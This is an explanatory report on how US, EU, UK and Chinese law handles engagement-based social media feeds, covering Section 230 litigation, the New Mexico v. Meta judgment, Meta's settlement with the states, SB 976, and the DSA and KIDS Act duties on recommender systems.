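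The other case, *Gonzalez v. Google*, concerned Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student whom Islamic State gunmen killed in Paris in 2015. Her family blamed YouTube's recommendations. The Ninth Circuit's *Reynaldo Gonzalez v. Google LLC* (2021), which dealt with three such lawsuits together, had dismissed most of the family's claims under Section 230. The Supreme Court found that the family's case seemed to fail for the same reasons as *Taamneh*, so it set aside the Ninth Circuit's decision and sent the case back without addressing Section 230, though many people had expected it to decide whether the statute covers recommendations.

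### Cause and the Buffalo shooting

On 14 May 2022, Payton Gendron, a white 18-year-old, murdered ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, and wounded three others. In 2023, he told a court that he believed what he read online and "acted out of hate" (Peltz, 2026, *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*). Survivors and victims' relatives sued Meta, Google, Reddit and other companies in four lawsuits.

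The claimants argued that the platforms' ranking systems had kept showing Gendron racist material. They also argued that features such as streaks, autoplay, endless scrolling and notifications at night made the platforms addictive whatever they displayed, and that his addiction had isolated him and made him easier to radicalize.

A trial judge let the claims proceed, but the Appellate Division reversed in July 2025. The majority relied on *Force* and *M.P.* to hold that Section 230 protected the recommendations. It also rejected the addiction theory. The claimants did not suggest that Gendron would have murdered anybody if he had become addicted to cat videos, so their case depended on what other people had posted. Even if it had not depended on those posts, the majority would have dismissed it because Gendron's crime broke the chain of causation.

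The dissenting judges focused on changes the companies could have made without reviewing posts, such as parental controls, age checks and fewer notifications. They compared these to removing Snapchat's speed filter. Their argument is stronger for notifications than for endless scrolling, since people keep scrolling partly because of what they find. The dissenters accepted that scrolling and autoplay involve other people's content to some extent. They also argued that Section 230 would not apply even to the recommendations, because an algorithm that selects different material for each user helps to "develop" it.

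New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, dismissed the claims by four votes to three on 23 November 2026. *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting* (Goldman, 2026) describes the unsigned majority opinion as six paragraphs long. The majority upheld the dismissal of claims against Discord, Amazon, Twitch and 4chan under Section 230 because the complaints did not specify which of their features were addictive. It did not decide whether Section 230 applied to Meta, Google, YouTube and Reddit. It held that Gendron's actions were not a foreseeable result of how these companies had designed their platforms, and were "so extraordinary as to sever the causal chain as a matter of law".

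Lawyers distinguish between two kinds of cause. A ranking system is a cause of an attack in the ordinary sense if the attack would not have happened without it. It is a legal, or "proximate", cause only if the connection is close and foreseeable enough for the company to be responsible. In a hypothetical feed with 100 million users, ten might commit a violent attack without its recommendations and thirty with them. The recommendations would then account for twenty of the thirty attacks, so they probably caused any given attack in the ordinary sense. The company could predict the total but not who would attack, and 99.99997% of its users would attack nobody.

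Judge Jenny Rivera, writing for the three dissenters, wanted juries to decide whether mass shootings had become common enough for companies to foresee that defective products might trigger one, according to Reuters' *Social media companies not liable for Buffalo mass shooting* (2026). Judge Caitlin Halligan, who provided the majority's fourth vote, pointed out that Gendron had planned the attack at length and said she knew of no court that had found provocative content to be the legal cause of a violent crime. She worried that liability would have almost no limit if a correlation between social media use and some kind of violence were enough.

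The companies' victory was limited. Halligan and the three dissenters, four of the seven judges, agreed that the claimants had properly alleged that the companies wrongfully designed addictive products. Halligan also doubted that the court's older test for Section 230, which protects "traditional editorial functions", could be used to tell whether modern platforms perform such functions. In a footnote, the majority limited its ruling to the case's "unusual facts", in which the platforms had allegedly harmed the gunman, who then harmed the claimants.

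That limit would matter in a case like *Anderson*, because Nylah Anderson was the user whom the feed allegedly harmed, and no criminal's decision came between the recommendation and her death. Even if the Ninth Circuit changed its view of Section 230, the Rohingya women would still have to explain how ranking posts led soldiers and civilians to attack villages.

### Which claims survive, and where

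These courts have treated the main kinds of claim as follows:

| Claim | Section 230 did not bar it | Section 230 barred it |
|---|---|---|
| The feed recommended a harmful post | Third Circuit | Second, Fourth and Ninth Circuits; New York's Appellate Division |
| The company's own feature encouraged dangerous behaviour, whatever others posted | Ninth Circuit (speed filter) | New York's highest court, where the complaint did not specify the feature |
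| The company had no adequate tool for reporting abuse | Ninth Circuit | |
| The company did not check users' age or identity | | Ninth Circuit |
| The company broke a promise to remove something | Ninth Circuit | |

Getting past Section 230 only lets a claimant continue the case, but that can be valuable because the company may then have to hand over internal documents about its ranking. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit refused to hear an early appeal by Meta in the litigation over social media addiction. The court regarded Section 230 as a possible defence to liability, not as a right to avoid being sued, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*. A company that fails to get a case dismissed may therefore have to go through a trial before an appeals court considers its Section 230 defence.

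Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Cope (2026) objects in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that services of every size will now face long, expensive lawsuits over what their users say. Meta can afford a trial, but a volunteer-run forum may settle a weak claim or delete lawful posts to avoid being sued.

The Supreme Court could resolve the conflict between the Third Circuit and the other circuits. So far it has avoided the question in *Gonzalez* and, in 2025, declined to hear *Doe v. Grindr*, in which the Ninth Circuit had applied Section 230 to a dating app that matched a child with adults. The Buffalo claimants are still considering what to do next, but their case is unlikely to settle the question because the ruling for Meta, Google and Reddit depends on New York's law of causation, which the US Supreme Court normally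 has no power to review.

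## US limits on the design of engagement-based feeds

The Buffalo ruling left room for claims that a feed's design harms its own users. In 2026, such arguments led to two jury verdicts, a court order and a settlement worth up to $17.1 billion.

### Suing over the design

Section 230 usually forbids courts to hold a company responsible for a harmful post that somebody else wrote. A claim about design instead concerns something the company itself made, such as a notification at two in the morning, which it could stop sending without reading anyone's posts. The New Mexico Department of Justice, which sued Meta in December 2023, says it deliberately based its case on Meta's own conduct in "designing and maintaining its products" rather than on Meta's role as a publisher.

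Claimants can also sue over a company's public statements. An assurance to parents that an app is safe, for example, is the company's own speech.

Design claims also fit the alleged injury better than claims about individual posts do. A teenager who has slept badly for three years can rarely trace the problem to a particular post, but the company's records may show how often the app was open at night.

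This approach works less well for ranking than for notifications, because changing the ranking changes which posts people see, while turning off a notification leaves the posts in place. In 2025 Nevada's Supreme Court nevertheless let the state sue TikTok over features allegedly designed to keep young users on the app. It reasoned that the claim rested on a duty to provide a reasonably safe app, not on a failure to remove other people's videos.

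### The Los Angeles verdict

On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a 20-year-old woman, known in court as K.G.M., who had used both companies' services since childhood. She argued that features such as autoplay and endless scrolling had made her use compulsive and damaged her mental health. TikTok and Snap, also defendants, settled before the trial. Because of Section 230, the judge told jurors to disregard the content of the posts and videos she had seen.

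The jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in the plaintiff's injuries and that both companies had failed to warn users of the risks. It held Meta 70% responsible and YouTube 30%. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta's share totaling $4.2 million and YouTube's $1.8 million. Both companies disputed the verdict, and Google, which owns YouTube, said it would appeal.

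These sums are trivial for both companies, but this was a test case for many similar claims. The verdict does not bind other juries and did not require either company to change its feed. It also does not separate the harm caused by ranking from the harm caused by autoplay or notifications.

School districts have sued too. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube all settled in May with Breathitt County, a small Kentucky district, a month before its trial. The district had sought more than $60 million for a 15-year programme to counteract the effects of social media on its pupils. The parties had chosen its case as a test for about 1,200 others.

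### New Mexico's two trials

In the first of two stages in New Mexico's case against Meta, a jury considered whether the company had misled people about the risks of its platforms. The judge told jurors to count the people under 18 in New Mexico who had used a platform because they were not properly informed of the risks, or who would not have used it if they had been. In March 2026 the jury counted 75,000 violations and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million.

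In the second stage, Judge Bryan Biedscheid decided without a jury whether Meta had created a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the general public. Past cases in the state involved polluted water and a smoky junkyard. Meta argued that a court can order a polluting factory to stop its emissions but not to close. Biedscheid accepted the comparison and applied it against Meta. In the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), dated 6 August, he treated the platforms as the factory, the posts and advertisements as its product, and psychological harm and the sexual exploitation of children as its pollution. Lubin (2026), who testified as an expert in the case, writes in *Why New Mexico v. Meta Matters* that no court had previously found that a social media platform caused a public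 nuisance.

Judge Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment. The state had asked for $3.7 billion (Salvatore, 2026, *Meta Owes $3.7B For 'Public Nuisance,' NM AG Tells Judge*). The judge cut the state's proposed 15 years of spending to five and reduced the amount further because other companies share responsibility.

For five years, Meta must also limit users under 18 in New Mexico to 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram. It must hide like counts from them by default and stop most notifications at night and during school hours.

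The limit averages three hours a day, so it will affect only heavy users. Meta's data showed that the top 1% of New Mexico teenagers by time on Facebook spent at least 290 minutes a day there. The limit would cut their use by at least 38%. Because it is monthly, a teenager could still spend ten hours a day on Instagram for nine days.

### Why the judge left the algorithm alone

New Mexico had also asked for changes to Meta's algorithms. Biedscheid had evidence that the company ranked posts for engagement and could have chosen another objective. An internal Meta presentation from June 2023 described ranking for teenagers as "especially driven by engagement terms". Arvind Narayanan, an expert on social media algorithms, testified that Meta could optimize for educational goals, ask users more often what they valued, or measure value over longer periods.

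The judge still granted no relief concerning the design of the algorithms. He called the state's requests "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable" and thought they would interfere unreasonably with Meta's business. He also concluded that they would probably violate the First Amendment and Section 230, because they would directly change how the platforms display content.

He did not restrict autoplay or infinite scroll either, although he found that they helped make the platforms "irresistibly compelling" for many teenagers. In his view, both features are closely tied to how users see other people's posts, while notifications and like counts are not. Meta's rivals also use them, and he had no power over companies outside the case. A restriction on Meta alone could have damaged its business and sent teenagers to other platforms. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 73%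 of US teenagers used YouTube daily and 57% used TikTok, compared with 50% for Instagram and 20% for Facebook.

The judge's two uses of Section 230 are hard to reconcile. He let the case proceed partly by relying on *Anderson v. TikTok*, which treats recommendations as the platform's own speech. If that is right, Section 230 should not prevent a court from regulating them. One possible defence is that a company held liable for a feed's overall effects can still decide how to reduce them, whereas an order about ranking would have the court make editorial decisions. But that argument is stronger under the First Amendment than under Section 230.

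The order's one constraint on recommendations bars Meta from recommending the account of anyone under 18 to an adult who has no existing connection with them. In an internal test in 2019, teenagers made up 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers", Meta's term for adults who interacted inappropriately with children. In 2020 an employee wrote that the "People You May Know" feature was responsible for 80% of the connections between adults and minors that broke Meta's rules.

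A court can check compliance with that rule because the number of forbidden recommendations should be zero, but there is no such test for "give more weight to well-being." A future claimant could ask for something measurable, such as a maximum weight on predicted comments in teenagers' feeds. That would answer the judge's first objection, but probably not his constitutional one.

### Meta's settlement with the states

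Most other states were suing Meta in federal court in California. On 10 August the Ninth Circuit refused to hear Meta's early appeal under Section 230, so the case went to trial on 18 August. Meta settled eight days later without admitting wrongdoing. The judge approved the agreement the same day, according to MLex's *Meta settlement with US states over addictive algorithms gets judge's approval* (2026).

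Published totals for the settlement differ. PPC Land reports that New Jersey's attorney general, who helped lead the case, announced between $12.1 billion and $17.1 billion, while Meta's figure is about $18 billion. AEI's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) describes a separate Texas agreement and gives a combined total of about $18 billion, which seems to explain the difference.

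Meta (2026) lists the following terms for users under 18, some of which become stricter if YouTube and TikTok accept similar rules:

| What the term affects | Initial rule | If YouTube and TikTok follow |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Two hours a day across both apps, unless a parent agrees to more | One hour a day on each app |
| Access | No feeds from midnight to 6 a.m. by default | No feeds from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
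| Notifications | Most muted from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. by default | Same |
| Display | Like counts hidden by default; autoplay can be turned off | Same |
| Ranking | A non-personalised feed is available | Same |

The stricter time limit would halve the allowance of a teenager who uses only Instagram, but it would not reduce the time of one who already divides two hours equally between the apps.

The only term that directly changes ranking is the option of a non-personalised feed. The states secured default protections on time and notifications, but they agreed that the non-personalised feed would apply only if teenagers choose it or their parents require it. Meta will remind teenagers that the option exists, but few people adjust such settings, so nearly all teenagers will probably keep the engagement-based feed.

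*What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports two criticisms of the deal. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group, objects that it relies on parents instead of confronting "default algorithms designed to keep kids from leaving the platforms". Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, points out that it does not address infinite scroll. But a settlement can go further than a court order because the company consents to it. Meta agreed to a control for autoplay and other measures that Judge Biedscheid had thought, three weeks earlier, he could not order.

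About 30% of the money also depends on Meta's rivals. According to Meta, the states will receive half of this roughly $5.3 billion only if YouTube adopts a one-hour limit, a night-time block and age checks and pays a matching amount, and the other half only if TikTok does the same. Meta's time limit and night-time block last five years, or ten if the rivals join. The conditional payments give the states a financial reason to pursue YouTube and TikTok, and partly address Meta's complaint that restricted teenagers move to another app.

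An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance every year for five years. But Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the reports will probably be confidential, so parents may never see the data. Individuals and school districts can continue their own lawsuits, and New Mexico is not part of the agreement.

### What counts as an "addictive feed"

Unlike Biedscheid, state legislatures can set rules for every platform at once. California's SB 976, which became law in 2024, defines an addictive feed as one that recommends or prioritizes items "generated or shared by users" based on information about the viewer or their device. A company needs verifiable parental consent to show such a feed to someone it knows is a minor. From 2027, companies will also have to assess whether users are minors. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *A California judge just called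 your feed a mirror, not free speech* that, by default, the law limits minors to one hour a day and turns personalisation off.

Under the definition's exceptions, a company can still show minors posts from accounts they have chosen to follow, private messages, and results for a search that it does not store in their profile. It can also offer the next item in an existing series from the same source, as long as audio or video does not start automatically.

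New York's SAFE for Kids Act, also from 2024, uses a very similar definition and likewise requires parental consent. It also requires consent for notifications about such feeds between midnight and 6 a.m., but sets no daily time limit. The consent requirement for feeds takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general completes the detailed rules she proposed in September 2025.

Neither law has a general exemption for education. Many educational services will still fall outside both laws because they write their own lessons rather than recommend material from users. A fixed series of lessons by one teacher also fits the exception for existing sequences if the videos don't play automatically. But a site that recommends teachers' uploads to pupils based on their past answers could need parental consent, even if it ranks the videos only by expected learning. The lack of an education exemption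 could matter because SB 976 does exempt services where users interact only to buy or review products, as well as feeds mainly for cloud storage.

A newer California law, AB 1709, restricts children's access to social media and also faces lawsuits. Such limits can reduce how many children see an engagement-based feed, but they do not change how the feed ranks posts for everyone else.

### Whether a personalised feed is speech

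The first attempt to block SB 976 largely failed. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit held that NetChoice, a trade association, could not challenge the feed rules on behalf of its members, because whether the rules were lawful might depend on how each company's algorithm worked. But it blocked the requirement to hide like counts by default, as a restriction on speech. Biedscheid later ordered Meta to hide them, reasoning that like counts had little connection with content.

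Meta, TikTok and YouTube then challenged the law too. On 5 August 2026 Judge Edward Davila, of the federal trial court in San Jose, refused to suspend it while their cases continue. The companies relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which the Supreme Court protected platforms' choices about which posts to allow. Davila accepted that removing posts about self-harm expresses a value judgement, but he called a personalised feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". He wrote that a platform recommends cat videos because it predicts that a user will watch them, not because its directors believe that cats are good.

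The ruling is narrow. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) quotes the order's finding that the companies had "failed to show at this stage of litigation" that their feeds were expressive. The companies have appealed, and they could still produce evidence that their feeds apply editorial standards.

Techdirt objects that the result protects a company when it blocks speech but not when it recommends speech, and notes that *Moody* left the status of such feeds open. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law that restricted sales of violent video games to children, so concern for children does not by itself justify restricting speech.

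Davila's example is less persuasive about the feed as a whole than about cat videos, because directors who may have no opinion on cats still chose the feed's objective. A newspaper that chooses stories because they sell copies has made a similar decision, and it has First Amendment protection. A feed can also change the interests it supposedly reflects, as the 2023 experiment on X suggests.

The state's best reply is that SB 976 favours no subject or opinion, and that minors can still search for any post and follow any account. Even if a higher court decides that personalised feeds are speech, it could uphold the law as a limited rule about how companies deliver that speech.

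If Davila's reasoning survives, states may find feeds easier to regulate the more their ranking depends on engagement alone. A company that ranks health videos by trustworthiness, or lessons by what they teach, can more plausibly claim to be expressing a judgement. That gives companies a legal reason to include other goals in their ranking, but also to add a token quality score and call the whole feed editorial.

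### Disputed evidence of addiction

All these measures are based on the assumption that the feeds harm young people, and experts disagree about how much. In the New Mexico case, Zachary Ward, an expert in health science, used a 2023 survey of the state's pupils to estimate that 21% of children aged 11 to 17 with at least one mental health concern would not have had it without social media, a share known as the attributable fraction. These children make up one in ten of everyone in that age group, which implies that nearly half of the group has a mental health concern.

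This estimate may not isolate the effect of social media. Ward adjusted for other influences that the survey had recorded, but the survey could not have recorded all of them, and unhappy teenagers may turn to social media more. The same problem affects another figure in the judgment, that high-school students who used social media more than once an hour were 36% more likely to have symptoms of depression.

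The psychologist Jean Twenge testified that most studies that follow teenagers over time also point to harm, as do experiments in which people quit or cut back on social media. Three experts for Meta replied that research had not definitively shown that social media causes mental health problems. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies had likewise concluded that the research did not support a causal effect on adolescent health across the population. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court considered the analysis by Meta's experts too restrictive and preferred to weigh all the evidence together. Courts normally decide civil cases this way, since a claim needs only to be more likely true than not, but this doesn't settle the scientific question.

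The word "addiction" is disputed, since the main US psychiatric manual does not list social media addiction as a disorder. Techdirt argues that the label can harm people by convincing them that they can't change their habits. Biedscheid avoided the issue by ruling that the design harmed teenagers whether one called the result addiction or "problematic use". In August 2022, Meta's own researchers reported that 18.3% of the teenagers who used Instagram each week behaved in ways associated with "problematic use".

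The evidence is better for specific features than for ranking. Turning off autoplay shortened viewing in the Netflix trial, and a 2020 Meta presentation linked fewer notifications to fewer sessions and less time spent. Ward's figures cover social media as a whole, so they cannot separate the effect of engagement-based ranking from that of cruel messages, or Instagram's effect from Snapchat's. This evidence supports limits on notifications and autoplay, where a company can measure the results, more than the assumption that a different ranking would end a mental health crisis.

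### Checking ages

Rules for minors work only if the company knows who is a minor. Biedscheid called age verification the key to making Meta's platforms safe for adolescents but ordered only what Meta had proposed, which he described as "far from ideal or sufficient". Twelve-year-olds lack the identity documents and long record of online activity that adults usually have. The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act also restricts the data companies can collect from children under 13, including data that would help a model recognize them.

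Even a low error rate in age estimation would affect many people. In March 2024 Instagram had about 195,000 monthly users aged 13 to 17 in New Mexico and about 1,031,000 adult users. If an age model wrongly classified 5% of each group, it would treat nearly 10,000 teenagers as adults and about 52,000 adults as minors. Those adults would have to accept the restrictions or prove their age. Techdirt is concerned that under SB 976 California's attorney general can decide which age checks companies must use, and could require intrusive ones.

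Under the settlement, Meta has a year to start distinguishing children under 13, teenagers and adults to specified standards of accuracy. Meta wants app stores to supply verified ages instead. That would spare users from proving their age to every app, but it would give Apple and Google more control over who can use what.

### Whether the objective changes

None of these measures requires a company to rank for anything other than engagement:

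| Measure | Effect on ranking | Effect on the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles verdict | None ordered | None, though further damages could make engagement less profitable |
| New Mexico order | No recommending minors to unconnected adults | None |
| Meta's settlement | Optional non-personalised feed | None unless the user or a parent changes the feed |
| SB 976 and SAFE for Kids Act | No personalised feed for minors without parental consent | None directly |

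The two statutes come closest, because they can remove an engagement-based feed by default. But they regulate the information a system uses, not the goal it is designed for. If an app shows every teenager the day's most-commented posts in the same order, it ranks posts by engagement, but neither law restricts it because the feed is not personalised. A feed that ranks teachers' videos by how much each pupil is likely to learn, based on the pupil's earlier mistakes, could count as addictive under both laws.

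A time limit has a similar weakness. It reduces the time a company can get from a teenager, but the system can still fill the permitted two hours with whatever the teenager is most likely to click on. EU law lets regulators challenge addictive design more directly.

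## Duties on ranking in the European Union, the United Kingdom and China

The US measures mostly let companies choose the goals of their feeds. The European Union, the United Kingdom and China regulate ranking itself, and a few of their rules come close to setting its goal.

The EU's main law on ranking is the Digital Services Act (DSA). Its hosting exemption concerns liability for illegal posts, but other articles apply to recommender systems even if every post is lawful. Some of these cover all online platforms except small firms. The strictest cover only services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises these very large platforms and can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

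### Article 27: explaining the ranking

Article 27 requires platforms to describe the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, in plain language. According to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the description must explain why the platform suggests certain information, and must include the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. If a platform offers several rankings, users must be able to switch between them directly from the feed.

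Engineers can comply without changing the ranking, but they have to keep the description accurate as the system changes. This is harder when a company retunes its weights every few weeks, as X does.

An accurate description can still tell users little. In the earlier example of a repair video and a political quarrel, the quarrel ranked higher once the weight on comments passed 33. A company with a weight of 10 and another with a weight of 50 could both write that they consider how long users will watch and how likely users are to comment, though only the second would rank the quarrel higher. The second company would have to explain why comments matter so much to its ranking, but Article 27 does not expressly require it to publish the weight.

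Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal scholars, called the article "some progress" at a time when platforms disclosed much less about recommendations than about content moderation. Budzinski and Karg (2022), in *Algorithmic Search and Recommender Systems in the Digital Services Act*, criticized the DSA for relying mainly on transparency to deal with distorted competition and ideological bias. Regulators, however, can learn more than users, because Article 40 lets them require a very large platform to explain the design, logic and testing of its recommender system.

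### Articles 34 and 35: assessing and reducing risks

Article 34 requires very large platforms to assess the "systemic risks" of their services at least once a year, and before they launch any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks fall into four groups: the spread of illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, harm to elections and public debate, and harm to public health, children or people's well-being. The assessment must cover how the recommender system influences these risks. Article 35 requires the platforms to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks, which can include changing the ranking.

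An engineer at such a company therefore can't judge a new ranking only by whether it lengthens sessions. The tests also have to measure what content the ranking exposes people to, including the small group who see the most of that content.

The European Commission's latest case against TikTok shows why averages are not enough. In November 2026, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* described a "rabbit hole" effect, in which the feed recommends more of one type of content the more a user interacts with it. This can be harmful when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image.

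Suppose a feed gives each subject the same share of today's videos as it had of yesterday's watch time. Sad videos start at 5% of the feed, and a lonely teenager watches each one for twice as long as any other video. Their share rises to about 10% the next day, 17% the day after, and 63% after five days. Hardly any other user's feed changes, so the average share across users barely moves. The engineer could cap sad videos at 10% of anyone's feed, or stop counting time spent watching them as a sign of interest. Both require a model that can recognize sad videos.

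### The findings against TikTok

The November finding was the third against TikTok in 2026. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) lists the earlier two, one in July on the protection of minors and one in February on addictive design. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) named infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the "highly personalised recommender system" as addictive features, and found that TikTok had not adequately assessed how they could harm users.

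TikTok already offered screen-time and parental controls, but the Commission thought they were too easy to dismiss or overlook. According to Computer Weekly, the Commission said TikTok needs to change its "basic design", for example by disabling infinite scroll over time, introducing effective breaks and adapting the recommender system. These demands go further than the New Mexico order, in which the judge declined to order changes to either scrolling or the algorithm.

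All three findings are preliminary, so TikTok can contest them before the Commission makes a final decision. TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). The Commission had opened its investigation two years earlier, in February 2024, and TikTok's feed may have changed since then.

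In 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain, with a programme that paid users in points for watching and liking videos. The Commission opened a case in April, and by August TikTok had made a binding commitment to withdraw the programme from the EU. Whether a company has removed a rewards programme is much easier to agree on than whether it has adapted a recommender system enough.

### Other cases, and the problem of vague risks

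The Commission is also investigating Meta and X over how they rank content. In April 2024 it began examining Meta's policy of demoting political posts in recommendations. In May it opened a case on whether Facebook's and Instagram's algorithms encourage addiction in children and create rabbit holes.

The Commission opened its investigation of X in December 2023. In January 2025 it asked for internal documents about X's recommender system and ordered the company to keep records of future changes. A year later it extended the investigation to X's move to a ranking system based on Grok, the language model of its sister company xAI. The €120 million fine that the Commission imposed on X in December 2025 concerned its paid verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data, not its recommender system.

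In June 2025 the Commission accepted binding commitments from the online shop AliExpress, including promises to make its recommender system and advertising more transparent.

The main criticism of Articles 34 and 35, which the Meta cases illustrate, is that the risks are too vague to guide an engineer. Demoting political posts might make a feed less divisive, but it could also harm public debate, and the DSA sets no figure for how much political content a feed should contain. The company assesses its own product first, and may learn years later that the Commission disagrees.

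Dittmer (2026) concludes in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* that Europe needs binding design rules. Precise rules would be easier to follow and enforce than a broad duty, but also easier to evade, since a company told to remove infinite scroll could add a button that loads fifty more videos. A broad duty covers the button too, so there is a case for keeping that duty and adding specific rules for the features regulators understand best.

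Another criticism is that the Commission, a political body rather than an independent regulator, decides whether a platform has done enough to protect elections and public debate. The DSA doesn't let the Commission choose the posts in a feed, but a company that could be fined 6% of its turnover has a reason to rank posts the way it thinks the Commission would like.

### Article 38: a feed without profiling

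Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to assess things such as someone's interests or behaviour. An engineer therefore has to build a second ranking that works without a record of what the user has watched or liked. It could order posts by time, for example, or show what is popular in the user's country.

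When TikTok introduced its non-personalised feed in 2023, it said that the feed would show popular videos from the user's area and around the world. This removes the user's data from the ranking but still favours whatever other people watch, and Music Lab found that popularity depends partly on early luck. A chronological feed also has a drawback, since it contained more content from untrustworthy sources in the 2020 election study.

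Article 38 also lets platforms keep the profiled feed as the default, and few people change such settings. Facebook and Instagram had been returning people who did change it to the profiled feed when they moved to another part of the app or reopened it. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ruled against Meta in a case brought by Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital-rights group, and ordered it to keep Dutch users' choice until they changed it themselves. Meta said it would appeal. Engineers can fix the problem by storing the choice as one setting and applying it throughout the app.

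### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the EU's main law on unfair commercial practices. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), this Act and the KIDS Act, another recent proposal, would be the first EU laws to use the term "addictive design" in their operative text.

Article 17 of the proposal covers features that can encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling and streaks. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) explains in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that companies would largely have to provide an off switch. The Commission considered requiring these features to be off by default, but rejected the idea partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Among respondents to its consultation who supported EU action, 58%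 preferred an opt-in. These respondents chose to take part, so they probably favour restrictions more than the general public does.

Domínguez de Olazábal, of the campaign group European Digital Rights, compares the off switch to cookie banners, which annoy people without protecting them much. The Netflix trial, in which some viewers wanted autoplay back and others did not, suggests a third option of asking each new user to choose.

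An engineer would have to build these switches but could leave the ranking weights alone, unless a regulator found that the ranking itself manipulated users. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that the proposal treats continuing to use a service as a commercial decision. This makes it easier to argue that a ranking is manipulative, because companies could then break consumer law by distorting people's choice to keep scrolling, even if nobody bought anything.

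The proposal is not yet law. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have yet to take positions. If they adopt the current text, it will apply 12 months after it enters into force, and cases the Commission handles itself will carry fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

### A European rule on what to rank by

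The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed on 17 September 2026, comes much closer to setting an objective. Rijo (2026), in *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts*, reports that Article 10 would require recommender systems for anyone under 18 to give "primary weight" to preferences that users state explicitly. Recommendations based on implicit engagement signals, such as how long someone watched, would have to be off by default, and companies would have to evaluate their systems by measures of quality, safety and mental health.

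Suppose a 16-year-old has told an app that she wants videos about astronomy. On a scale from 0 to 1, a telescope video matches her request at 0.8 and a prank clip at 0.1. She has a 40% chance of finishing the telescope video and a 90% chance of finishing the clip. If the score weights her request at 0.2 and finishing at 0.8, the clip wins by 0.74 to 0.48. Under Article 10, the engineer would have to remove the finishing term by default, and the telescope video would win by 0.8 to 0.1. If she turned the engagement signals back on, the engineer would still have to give her request the larger weight. With weights of 0.6 for her request and 0.4 for finishing, the telescope video would win by 0.64 to 0.42.

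This is close to making stated preference the legal goal for teenagers' feeds. The weakness is that most teenagers will probably state very little, so the app will have to use another signal, such as popularity, or keep asking questions until people tap an answer just to dismiss them. Stated preferences can also be harmful, as with the earlier example of dieting videos, so the proposal adds a constraint against suggesting content that puts minors' safety at risk, including through repetition.

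The ranking rules might affect far more people than the age limits, which received most of the press coverage. According to Dreyer's *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*, services would have to apply the design duties to all users by default, presumably until they know that a user is an adult. The age limits would bar children under 15 from opening their own accounts on most social networks and video platforms, though parents could set up restricted accounts for 13- and 14-year-olds, with a limit of one hour a day.

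Dreyer also reports that the draft exempts non-profit encyclopaedias and educational and scientific repositories and services. California's SB 976 has no such general exemption for education. The European draft leaves the exempt services to choose their own objective.

This proposal also needs the agreement of the Parliament and the member states (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*). Until then, the rule for minors is Article 28 of the DSA, which requires "appropriate and proportionate" measures for their safety. The Commission's guidelines on that article are not binding. Published in July 2025, they run to more than 60 pages and include advice to adapt recommender systems (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*).

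### Children's feeds in the United Kingdom

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 is more specific than the DSA about what children should not see. It distinguishes "primary priority" content, which is pornography and material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, from "priority" content, such as bullying, serious violence and dangerous stunts. Ofcom, the media regulator, publishes codes of practice that explain how services can comply. A company that follows the codes counts as meeting its duties, but it can use other measures if it shows that they work. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

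The children's codes took effect in July 2025. If a service uses a recommender system and has a medium or high risk of such content, it should keep likely primary priority content out of children's feeds and give likely priority content little or no prominence. Large services should also let children say that they don't want to see more of something, and act on that feedback.

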